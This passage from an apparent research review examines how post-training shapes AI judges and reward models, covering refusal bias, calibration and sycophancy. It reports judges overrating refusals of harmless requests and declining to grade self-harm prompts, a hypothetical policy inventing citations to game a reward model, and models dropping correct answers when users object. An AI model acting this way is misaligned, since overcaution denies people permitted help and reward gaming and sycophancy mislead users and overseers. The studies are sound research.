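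The difference carried over to training. When one grader or the other labeled new answers for further rounds of DPO on Gemma 2B, the model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit score. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) also uses the implicit score to label new data, and reports that win rates fell in the third round. A prompted judge did no better in that round, as a Llama 3 8B model's win rate dropped from 21.8% to 16.9% with its labels.

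A developer can still turn a DPO-trained chatbot into a reward model by adding a scoring layer and training it on preferences. In the larger of the two checkpoint comparisons, starting from a DPO checkpoint made no detectable difference to accuracy. Lin and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because both of their graders started from the same instruction-tuned models and differed in how they learned to score.

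### What refusal training could do to a judge

Refusal training could help a judge recognize harmful answers. It could also make the judge overrate refusals of harmless requests or decline to grade at all. A single safety score can mix these effects, as it can for trained reward models.

Chat models recognize many harmful answers. Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, prompted as a judge, scored 86.8 on the safety part of RewardBench, well above the roughly 66 that a judge would get by always choosing the refusal.

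Model judges do worse on harder material. For *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had safety specialists write 576 prompts and compare 2,303 pairs of answers, with three people judging each pair. Eleven chat models agreed with the majority only 62–71% of the time, and all of them fell below 60% on self-harm. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the annotators had training and a detailed rubric that the models didn't get.

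Model judges make some mistakes because of alarming words. *OR-Bench* (2024), a test of whether chatbots refuse too much, reports that model judges could label the question "what are categorized as illegal methods for stock trading?" as toxic because it contains "illegal". In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B Instruct judged whether prompts asked for step-by-step instructions. It differed from the human raters on 43 of 182 prompts, and each time it labelled the prompt a request for instructions when they did not. It also made errors that would favour answering, marking an educational purpose on 36 prompts where the raters did not.

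### Human voters and model judges on the same refusals

The clearest evidence that models judge refusals leniently comes from *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025). Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge 49,938 of these contests again. A classifier with 88% accuracy sorted the answers by type, separating ethical refusals ("I can't help with that because it may be harmful") from technical ones ("I lack real-time data"). The table shows the results for each type of refusal, in percent.

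| Type of refusal | Judge | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Human voters | 8 | 51 | 41 |
| Ethical | GPT-4o | 31 | 50 | 19 |
| Ethical | Llama 3 70B | 27 | 58 | 15 |
| Technical | Human voters | 16 | 46 | 39 |
| Technical | GPT-4o | 27 | 59 | 14 |
| Technical | Llama 3 70B | 24 | 66 | 9 |

Ethical refusals won almost four times as often with GPT-4o as with people, but that ratio exaggerates the difference because the models declared far fewer ties. If GPT-4o had agreed with the voters except for splitting its extra decisions evenly between wins and losses, ethical refusals would have won 19% of the time. Only the 12 percentage points above that suggest a preference for them. The same calculation leaves 6 points for Llama. Both models gave technical refusals slightly fewer wins than an even split would, so there is no sign that they preferred those.

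Pasch's own analysis adjusts for the length of the answer, its similarity to the prompt and whether the other chatbot also refused. An ethical refusal then reduced the chance of winning by 32 points with human voters, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal reduced it by 20, 20 and 29 points respectively. People therefore penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, and both models did the opposite. A general preference for short or cautious answers wouldn't produce this difference.

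The study classified the answers but not the requests, so it doesn't show how many of the refusals were unnecessary. Some of the gap could come from judges correctly rewarding refusals of dangerous requests.

### Whether users are the right standard

A judge that is stricter than users may be applying a policy its developer chose. Pasch makes this point without saying whether the judge or the users are right. A company may want its chatbot to refuse some requests because children use the chatbot or because the law requires it to refuse, even if its customers find the refusals annoying.

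Some evidence suggests that users dislike refusals. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compared conversations in which the same model received nearly identical risky prompts and happened to refuse some and answer others. A refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message in seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough results. The other six showed no clear effect.

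But dislike is a poor guide to whether a refusal was justified. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people rated how ethically appropriate various chatbot responses were. How the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in their ratings, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. Flat refusals got the most negative reactions, and partial help got the least negative. If people give the user's intent so little weight, a judge that copied their ratings would be a bad safety grader.

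The defence has limits. A deliberate policy belongs to the company that trained the judge, so a developer who uses GPT-4o to grade another chatbot adopts some of OpenAI's policy, perhaps without meaning to. A policy should also depend on what an answer contains, but judges can be swayed by superficial features.

### An apology in front of a harmful answer

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this by adding a sentence such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of an answer and leaving the rest unchanged. If the original contained ten tweets promoting a conspiracy theory, the new version still contained all ten. They then asked each judge to pick the safer version or call a tie, which was always the correct verdict.

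They also ran a more realistic test with answers from two different chatbots, adding the apology to all of one chatbot's answers and measuring how much its win rate changed. The table gives the results for seven of the eleven judges. In the first column, +100 would mean the judge always chose the apology and −100 that it always chose the original.

| Judge | Same answer with and without apology | Change in win rate between chatbots |
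|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The effect is much smaller when the answers differ, so the apology mostly decides comparisons that are otherwise close. Even so, a change of 13 or 15 points could reverse the ranking of two similar chatbots. The order of the answers mattered more in this second test, changing win rates by up to 29 points.

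Other surface features had less influence. Longer wording and a friendly closing offer of help barely changed win rates, and a fake citation lowered them by up to 8 points. Judges that agreed with people could still be swayed by these cues.

All eleven judges are post-trained chat models, yet even the direction of the apology's effect varies among them. Cohere's Command R penalized the apology, while the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected by it. Refusal training therefore doesn't automatically teach judges to reward apologetic language. The details of each model's training must matter, but Cohere, OpenAI and the others don't publish enough to show which ones.

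Combining judges helps somewhat. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got the best results from a majority vote of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which they chose partly for their opposing biases. The panel was still sensitive to apologies and answer order. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a safety audit with about 14 million judge verdicts, also uses judges from two model families, in case one family shares the safety standards of the chatbots under test.

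### Where a liking for refusals could come from

A judge might learn to favour refusals from its refusal training, or from preference data if the labelers were told to reward refusals. The instructions in the judging prompt might also cause this preference, in which case the same model would grade differently with a different prompt.

The same model can give very different verdicts depending on its instructions. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with two different prompts to decide whether answers were refusals. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with people and 1 is perfect agreement, one prompt scored 0.48 and the other 0.81. This evidence comes from a related task, since the model was labeling refusals, not judging which answer was better.

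In Pasch's study, however, the extra credit for ethical refusals more likely came from the models' training than from their instructions. Pasch used a standard judging prompt whose usual version asks about qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, and doesn't mention safety. Pasch also thinks training is the more likely source, but notes that the study doesn't identify a cause.

Lyu and Rahmani's experiment goes further and examines how a judge's labels affect another model's behaviour. They used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to label 443 pairs of answers to sensitive and harmless prompts in two ways. In the first, the model judged each answer directly, giving a verdict such as "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance". In the second, it only filled in a form about the prompt and the answer, recording details such as the topic and whether the answer was a refusal, and eight fixed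 rules turned the form into a verdict. The two methods preferred different answers in 93 of the pairs.

They used each set of labels to train Gemma 4 12B with DPO, five times each, and counted how often it refused harmless prompts that merely look dangerous:

| Labels | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Toxic prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.2 | 86.1 |
| Direct judge | 45.6 | 84.8 |
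| Rules, prompt read separately | 40.5 | 85.0 |
| Rules, prompt read with each answer | 44.6 | 85.1 |

With the judge's labels, Gemma refused harmless prompts 5.1 points more often than with the best rule-based labels, and there was no detectable difference on toxic prompts. Gemma already refused some prompts unnecessarily, and the judge's labels failed to remove those refusals rather than adding new ones.

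The last row suggests why. The rules were the same, but Llama described the prompt while looking at one of the answers, and most of the advantage over the judge disappeared. In 291 of the 481 initial pairs, Llama described the same prompt differently depending on which answer came with it. Perhaps a request looks more dangerous next to a refusal, which would make the refusal seem justified. Lyu and Rahmani didn't test that explanation, and the two ways of reading the prompt also used different calls to the model.

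The same Llama model produced all the labels, so the differences between them must come from the grading procedure, not the model's refusal training. The experiment is exploratory, though. It trained only one model, and the pairs came from a set selected by the rule-based method, which may have favoured that method.

No published study seems to compare otherwise identical judges with and without refusal training. Olmo 3 would suit such a test because its safety examples are in identifiable datasets. Researchers could repeat its post-training without those examples, then use the same prompt to have both versions choose between a refusal and a helpful answer to harmful and harmless requests. If refusal training only helps a judge recognize harmful requests, the two versions should differ only on those requests. If it creates a general bias toward refusals, the version with refusal training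 should also choose more refusals of harmless requests. Removing the safety data from only SFT or only DPO would show whether the preference data are responsible.

### Judges that decline to grade

A judge can also refuse to grade. When Lyu and Rahmani asked Llama 3.3 70B to fill in a grading form for each of 200 prompts, it failed on eight, writing a refusal or encouraging the user to seek help instead. All eight were among the 22 self-harm prompts labeled harmful in the test set, so the failure rate was 4% overall but 36% in that group. The model completed the form for all 19 self-harm prompts that only looked harmful.

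Lipphardt (2026) compared how chatbots moderate content on their websites and through their APIs, using GPT-4o and Claude Haiku as judges. According to a summary by Lantern, Gemini 2.5 Flash was meant to be a third judge, but it blocked every attempt for safety reasons. The judges only had to say how heavily a response had been moderated, and the other two models completed the whole task. Kireyev had a milder version of this problem when OpenAI's content filter rejected some of the conversations that GPT-5.4 mini was supposed to label. A second classifier labeled most of the rejected conversations.

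These cases may have different causes. A content filter is separate software that can block a request regardless of what the model would have written, so Kireyev's missing labels aren't evidence about refusal training. Gemini's automatic blocks may also have come from a filter. Llama's failures are better evidence, because the model itself wrote the refusals. *OR-Bench* avoided the problem by choosing Mistral 7B Instruct to answer suspicious prompts, on the grounds that models with more safety training would reject them.

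Missing verdicts are easy to mishandle because they cluster in the most dangerous material. If researchers drop them, the judge looks more accurate than it is, and any model trained on its labels gets fewer examples of the cases where safety matters most. A reward model always outputs a score, so if refusal training has left its starting checkpoint bad at handling self-harm, it would give a wrong score without any error message.

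## What post-training does to calibration, and whether a reward model inherits it

When a reward model compares two responses in a conversation about self-harm, the gap between their scores could warn a developer of a possible misjudgment. A gap close to zero implies that the model gives each response about a 50% chance of being the better one, and the developer could send such pairs to a person. This works only if the implied probabilities match how often the reward model is right. Post-training makes chat models' probabilities less reliable, so reward models that start from chat models might be overconfident too.

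### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (bin's share of all predictions × |share right − average confidence|)

Suppose a grader compares 100 pairs of answers:

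| Confidence | Pairs | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

The grader's ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08. It is overconfident because it is right less often than its confidence implies.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can bring its ECE to zero by always reporting its overall accuracy. This grader is right 69% of the time, so if it gave every pair 0.69, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for finding doubtful cases. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), doesn't have this problem. The grader in the table scores 0.210, and a grader that always reported 0.69 would score 0.214, where lower is better.

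Preference data creates another problem for measuring calibration, according to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024). If the prediction is the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one, the outcome is always 1, so a reward model can get an ECE of zero only if it is always certain and always right. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by counting every pair twice, once in each order.

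### Calibration from stage to stage

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 both found that RLHF harms calibration on multiple-choice questions. Developers have mostly stopped publishing such results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine more recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration figures in any of them. The recent evidence therefore comes from outside researchers working mostly with open models.

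In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are calibrated when they answer in their own words. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped the ones with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. For example, if 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

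They ran more than 650 of these tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and mathematics questions. Base models that answered directly, even small ones, were nearly always well calibrated. Many of the post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident. To separate the effects of SFT and DPO, they compared Mistral 7B with a version after SFT and a version after SFT and DPO. The base and SFT models were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated.

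Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on proper losses, which a model minimises, on average, by giving the true probabilities. The next-token loss in pretraining and SFT is proper. Suppose a model answers "yes" with 70% probability to a group of similar yes-or-no questions, but "yes" is right for only 60% of them. Its average loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, so training pushes the model towards 60%. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when it has no such easy improvements left. They then argue, with partial proofs, that pretraining finds the improvements that are simple for the model to learn.

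Reinforcement learning creates a different incentive. If the same model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it averages 0.52 points when it says "yes" 60% of the time, 0.54 at 70% and 0.60 at 100%. The best policy is therefore always to say "yes", however uncertain the answer is. A drift penalty stops the policy short of that, but still leaves it too confident. DPO trains the model to separate preferred answers from rejected ones, not to match how often each answer is right, so it doesn't use a proper loss for answers either.

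### Supervised tuning can do damage too

Other experiments contradict the theory's implication that SFT is harmless. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to choose at random according to stated odds, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They repeated each request 200 times and measured the total variation distance between the results and the target, which is the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. A model that always outputs A is 0.30 away from a 70/30 split.

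They tested every stage of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, on five such targets:

| Stage | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 |
| After SFT | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After RLVR | 0.442 |

SFT added 0.085, DPO added 0.090, and RLVR added 0.031. Extra training alone doesn't explain the increase. A version of Qwen2.5 pretrained on trillions more tokens, mostly for coding, scored 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203 (lower is better). The Instruct version scored 0.540. In another test, Jang and colleagues added the weight changes from instruction tuning to the base model in increasing amounts, and the distance grew as they added more.

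These distances show that post-training concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, which makes overconfidence likely. They don't measure calibration error, because the requests have no right answers. A model could be poor at imitating dice and still give well-calibrated probabilities for its answers about chemistry.

*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) provides more direct evidence against SFT. Huang, Lu and Zeng tuned the same base models on three instruction datasets, without preference optimization, and measured ECE on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.113 after tuning on Alpaca, 0.050 after a Tülu 3 mixture and 0.038 after OpenHermes, so changing only the SFT data changed the error threefold. Gemma 2 2B had an ECE between 0.34 and 0.36 with all three datasets.

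These results can fit the theory, because a proper loss encourages calibration on data like the training data, and instruction datasets contain little that resembles MMLU or a request to imitate a weighted coin. Pretraining data are broad enough that almost any ordinary question resembles something in them. After SFT, a model may therefore stay calibrated on the SFT examples but lose calibration elsewhere.

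### The part played by the chat format

Researchers usually test base models with plain text and chat models with a chat template, so the format could cause some of the apparent damage to calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of the template from that of tuning by also testing instruction-tuned models without the template. They used the probabilities each model gave to the four answer letters on MMLU. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE).

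| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised ECE by 0.131 on average and the template added another 0.027, about a sixth of the total increase. Accuracy improved even as calibration worsened, rising 3.7 points from tuning and 1.1 from the template. The effect on calibration varied widely between models: ECE rose little for Llama 3.1 70B, but for Gemma 3 4B it rose to nearly seven times that of the base version.

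Each tuned model in this study had been through its developer's whole post-training process, so the results can't show which stage was responsible.

### What a prompted judge inherits

A prompted judge that outputs "A" or "B" uses the same final layer as a model answering a multiple-choice question, so it should have much the same problem. This matters little if a developer only counts which answer won, because a judge that assigns 99% probability to an answer when it should assign 60% still picks the same winner. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that miscalibrated judges bias win rates and rankings, which is most plausible when people average the judge's probabilities or use them to decide which examples to keep.

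Having a model write out its reasons first does not fix its calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory applies only when a model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. A model that has to work through a problem usually can't do that. In their mathematics tests, even base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on harder problems. A judge that reasons before its verdict could therefore be underconfident or overconfident.

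Another option is to ask the judge for a percentage. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe distributions that it couldn't sample from. On their five targets, its distance from the target was 0.03 when it described the odds and at least 0.43 when it sampled, whatever the prompt. Describing the odds was easy there because the user had just stated them, but they also tested GPT-4o on 100 opinion questions with real survey results. When asked once for the distribution of answers, its estimate was within 0.22 of the survey, compared with 0.46 for the combined answers of 100 simulated respondents.

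Stated percentages were poorly calibrated in the other study, however. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked tuned models in the chat format how confident they were in each possible answer, ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The survey questions were about what other people think, while the confidence questions were about whether an answer was correct, and this difference may matter for grading. Asking a judge what share of readers would prefer answer A is closer to the survey task, so that wording seems worth trying.

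Judge models should also avoid rating answers that appear in their own turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer in either the user's message or the assistant's turn, and asked how likely it was to be correct. When the answer was in the assistant's turn, confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average, depending on how they asked, and calibration was worse. The usual judging prompt avoids this problem because it puts both answers in the user's message. A chatbot asked to rate the reply it has just given still has the problem, but a developer can fix it by pasting the reply into a new user message.

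### A new layer and a new loss

A reward model does not use the damaged word probabilities, because developers remove the layer that produces them. They then train the model with a loss that is a proper scoring rule for preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this training as logistic regression on differences in score.

Suppose a reward model gives a large group of training pairs a score gap of 1.5, which implies that people will agree with its ranking 82% of the time. If they agree only 70% of the time, the average loss on these pairs is 0.65. Shrinking the gap to 0.85, which implies 70% agreement, lowers the loss to 0.61. If the model is overconfident by the same factor everywhere, training can correct this by only scaling down the new layer's weights. The loss therefore pushes the reward model's preference probabilities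 toward the actual agreement rates, even if the starting checkpoint's word probabilities were poorly calibrated.

DPO minimises the same logistic loss, with its implicit score in place of the new layer's output. The loss is proper for the model's preference probabilities, so it encourages the model to predict correctly how often people prefer one answer to another. But it is not proper for the probabilities of the answers themselves, so it does nothing to keep them in line with how often the answers are right.

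The correction isn't guaranteed even on familiar data. Most pairs have a single label, so a model that memorises them can keep lowering its training loss by widening the gaps between scores, even after its predictions on other pairs have stopped improving. Nakkiran and colleagues give a similar explanation for overconfident image classifiers, whose developers often continue training to improve accuracy while the test loss rises. Reward model developers who choose a second pass over the data because it improves a benchmark score could likewise be accepting more overconfidence in exchange.

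### Why calibration can fail on new answers

The loss corrects probabilities only for the kinds of answers in the preference data. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the fitted reward model a local approximation and notes that a policy trained on its scores can change later comparisons.

Suppose answers that cite a source won 88% of the comparisons in the training data, and the reward model learned to add 2 points for a citation. A 2-point gap corresponds to an 88% predicted chance of winning, so the model is calibrated. A policy trained on these scores then learns to invent citations. People now prefer the answer with a citation only half the time, but the unchanged reward model still predicts 88%, so it is badly overconfident.

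This would happen with any starting checkpoint, but earlier tuning could make it worse by changing the internal features from which the new layer computes its score. Huang, Lu and Zeng draw on a theorem that sets an upper limit on calibration error on unfamiliar data. The limit is higher when a model's features largely duplicate one another, and they cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning can make features less diverse. If instruction tuning does this, a reward model would inherit the less diverse features even though it discards the output layer. But the theorem gives only an upper limit, under restrictive assumptions, so less diverse features may not worsen calibration. They also applied the theorem to models that write answers, not to reward models.

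### Measurements on reward models

*RewardUQ* comes close to testing whether the starting checkpoint matters. It trained reward models from Alibaba's Qwen3 models and from versions of them that Skywork had already turned into reward models, but it did not compare base models with chat models. The starting checkpoint and model size had the largest effects on a score that combines accuracy with confidence. Methods that froze the language model and trained only small additions depended heavily on a good starting checkpoint, while methods that also adjusted the language model were less sensitive to it. This suggests that ordinary reward model training, which adjusts all the weights, can overwrite some of what the reward model inherits.

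Reward models trained from the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on about 62,000 pairs were fairly well calibrated, with an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench, whose prompts and answers came from different sources than the training data. The researchers had first ruled out settings with an ECE above 0.05 on data like the training data, so other reward models may well be worse calibrated.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also suggests that training a model to grade improves calibration. Its Qwen2.5 32B baseline had an ECE of 0.267 and an accuracy of 69.6% on RewardBench. A grader of the same size, trained to assign probabilities to ordered ratings, had an ECE of 0.106 and an accuracy of 81.0%. An additional tuning method brought these to 0.052 and 90.9%.

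Accuracy and calibration improved together there, which seems to be common. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) calculated ECE for reward models on RewardBench 2 by converting each model's four scores into the probability that each answer is the best. Models with higher accuracy tended to have lower ECE. The link was strongest for Safety and Focus and weakest for Math and precise instruction following, possibly because one small slip makes a math or instruction-following answer completely wrong.

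Part of the correlation between higher accuracy and lower ECE could be automatic. A reward model that is almost certain about everything has an ECE roughly equal to its error rate, so if most reward models are very overconfident, the more accurate ones will have lower ECE without estimating their uncertainty any better. The correlation therefore doesn't settle whether tuned starting checkpoints, which usually produce more accurate reward models, also produce better-calibrated ones.

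### What the Ties scores mean

The Ties domain of RewardBench 2, where each question has several correct answers, provides another indirect clue. Chat models themselves handle such questions poorly. GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of its replies when Jang and colleagues asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100. A reward model that inherited arbitrary preferences like this might score "red" far above "indigo" as a color of the rainbow.

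Malik and colleagues combine two tests in the Ties score. The reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should exceed the gap between the best- and worst-scored correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers red, green and indigo 3.0, 2.6 and 2.2, and the incorrect answer brown 1.0. It passes both tests because every correct answer scores above brown, and the 1.2-point gap between indigo and brown exceeds the 0.8-point gap between red and indigo. If it gave red 6.0 instead, the gap between red and indigo would grow to 3.8 points and the model would fail the second test.

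Tuned checkpoints had their largest lead over base models in the Ties domain. Starting from the Instruct version instead of the base model raised the score from 54.1 to 76.4 for Llama and from 71.1 to 87.6 for Qwen. The Tülu 3 checkpoints also beat the Llama base model, and the later stages did no worse than SFT. If reward models inherited the tendency to concentrate on one answer, one would expect the opposite result. The domain has only 102 prompts, but gains of 16 and 22 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

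The Ties score isn't strictly a measure of calibration, though, because it never compares a probability with how often people agree. Multiplying every score by 10 would make the implied probabilities more extreme but leave the results of both tests unchanged, so a reward model could get a perfect Ties score and be wildly overconfident. Tuned checkpoints might also do better simply because they are better at identifying correct answers, since the published score doesn't separate the two tests. Thies and colleagues left Ties out of their calibration measurements because it doesn't fit a test with one best answer.

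There is enough evidence to doubt that reward models inherit an arbitrary preference among good answers, but much less on whether their confidence is well calibrated. Researchers could test this directly with the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained from the base and Instruct versions of Llama and Qwen. They could use these models to score new answer pairs that have known human votes, including some written by a policy after PPO, and compare ECE and Brier scores between the models trained from base and those trained from Instruct.

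### Remedies

Label smoothing reduces overconfidence during SFT. Normally, the training target gives the correct next token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. With smoothing, the correct token gets slightly less and the rest is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary, so the model gains nothing by becoming completely certain. Huang, Lu and Zeng spread 10% of the probability in this way. These are their MMLU results after tuning on the Tülu 3 mixture:

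| Model | ECE without | ECE with | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.096 | 0.028 | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.050 | 0.012 | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.341 | 0.020 | 53.3% | 53.1% |

Smoothing greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The benefit was smaller for Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. According to the researchers, a small model with a large vocabulary has trouble concentrating its probability on one token, so it has less overconfidence to remove. These models had only SFT, and later DPO or reinforcement learning could bring the overconfidence back. Smoothing should help a prompted judge built from such a model, but whether it helps a reward model is unclear.

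A similar remedy works on preference data. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* added noise to the labels in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and found that calibration error on RewardBench fell as the noise increased. If noise flips 10% of the labels, a type of answer that used to win 90% of its comparisons wins only 82%, so the reward model learns smaller gaps between scores. Smaller gaps can improve calibration only if the reward model was overconfident, so the result suggests that these models were overconfident without the added noise.

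Developers can also calibrate a reward model after training it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends adding a calibration layer when an application needs reliable probabilities. The simplest version divides every score by a constant, chosen to fit a set of new human comparisons. In the earlier example, dividing by about 1.8 would lower the implied probability from 82% to 70%. This doesn't change any rankings, so accuracy and best-of-N results stay the same.

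In PPO, dividing every score by 1.8 has the same effect on the ideal policy as multiplying the drift penalty β by 1.8. Developers already adjust β, so ordinary tuning can fix most of the harm from a reward model that is overconfident by the same factor everywhere. A reward model that is well calibrated on mathematics but overconfident about self-harm is harder to correct, because no single constant or value of β suits both. Developers would need human comparisons on each kind of prompt even to notice the difference.

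## Whether graders inherit sycophancy

Post-training can make a chat model sycophantic as well as too confident. A sycophantic model favours agreement with the user over accuracy. When answering questions, it might correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, then switch to Sydney when the user objects. A sycophantic grader scores "Yes, it's Sydney" above a polite correction when the user in the conversation believes the capital is Sydney. Developers build many graders from chat models that give way to users, but this doesn't prove that the graders reward giving way.

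### The same models as answerers and judges

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested eight chat models both in conversation and as judges. They paired each model's answers to multiple-choice questions with conflicting answers from other models. In the conversation test, a user sent the other model's full reasoning as a rebuttal. In the judging test, the model saw both answers side by side and had to pick the more accurate one. The table shows how often, in percent, each model chose the wrong answer after answering correctly on its own.

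| Model | User's rebuttal | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6 | 25.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7 | 35.5 |

Seven of the eight models did worse in conversation, including Llama 3.3 70B, which dropped by 37 points. Tone mattered more than argument. The bare assertion "The answer should be C" overturned 76% of correct answers on average, while the full rebuttal overturned 45%.

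A model that gives in easily to users in conversation can be a much steadier judge. But the judging test didn't include a user with an opinion, so it doesn't show whether these models would favour an answer because the user believes it.

### Firmness, push and flips

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the stage of training at which answerers become sycophantic. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 have public SFT and DPO checkpoints, while the others have only a base and a released version. The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU.

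The researchers put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a question and read the probabilities that the model gave to the answer letters. They used three measures:

firmness = log(probability of the model's own answer ÷ probability of the suggested answer), without the claim

push = firmness − the same quantity with the claim present

flip = the suggested answer becomes the model's top choice

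A flip can happen only if the push is at least as large as the firmness. Suppose the right answer is C, the user suggests B, and the claim gives the same push of 2.0 to a base model and a tuned model:

| Model | C and B without the claim | Firmness | C and B with the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% and 20% | 1.1 | 26% and 65% | Flips to B |
| Tuned | 96% and 2% | 3.9 | 85% and 13% | Stays with C |

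The claim influenced both models equally, but only the base model changed its answer. Researchers who counted changed answers would conclude that tuning had made the model more independent.

This happened in the real models too. Post-training made them between two and twenty times firmer, depending on the lineage and dataset. On MMLU, the released models typically gave their answers a probability of 0.89 or more, though only 57–71% of those answers were right. This firmness is closely related to the overconfidence that post-training causes. It made the released models flip less often than their base models when a claim came before the question, although the claim pushed them no less.

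### Deference to a claim in the prompt

Every base model already deferred to claims, and some sources moved it more than others. Yao and colleagues chose ten comparisons between sentences, such as whether a professor's statement pushes a model more than one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Across five pairs of base and released models and four datasets, the same sentence had the stronger effect on both models in 196 of 200 cases.

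Part of this deference is just a reaction to seeing an option's letter. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse any option, but it had at least half the effect of the professor's statement.

Post-training changed the strength of the effect more than its direction. In the base models, a professor's or user's opinion had an effect about 1 unit larger than the bare mention did. In the released OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, the difference was 2 to 4 units, while the Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 models stayed close to their shared base. Only the post-trained models gave slightly less weight to an unreliable source, so tuning also taught them something useful.

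### Capitulation after an objection

Yao and colleagues also let each model answer first and then replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," which gives no reason or alternative answer. They divided the questions each model had answered correctly into fifths by firmness.

When correct MMLU answers were grouped into fifths by firmness, the base models gave up at most 20% of the answers in every fifth except the two least firm for Qwen2.5, and almost none in the firmest. The released models gave up more than half of the answers in the least firm fifth and between 6% and 52% in the firmest. Every post-trained checkpoint capitulated to some extent, including those trained with SFT alone.

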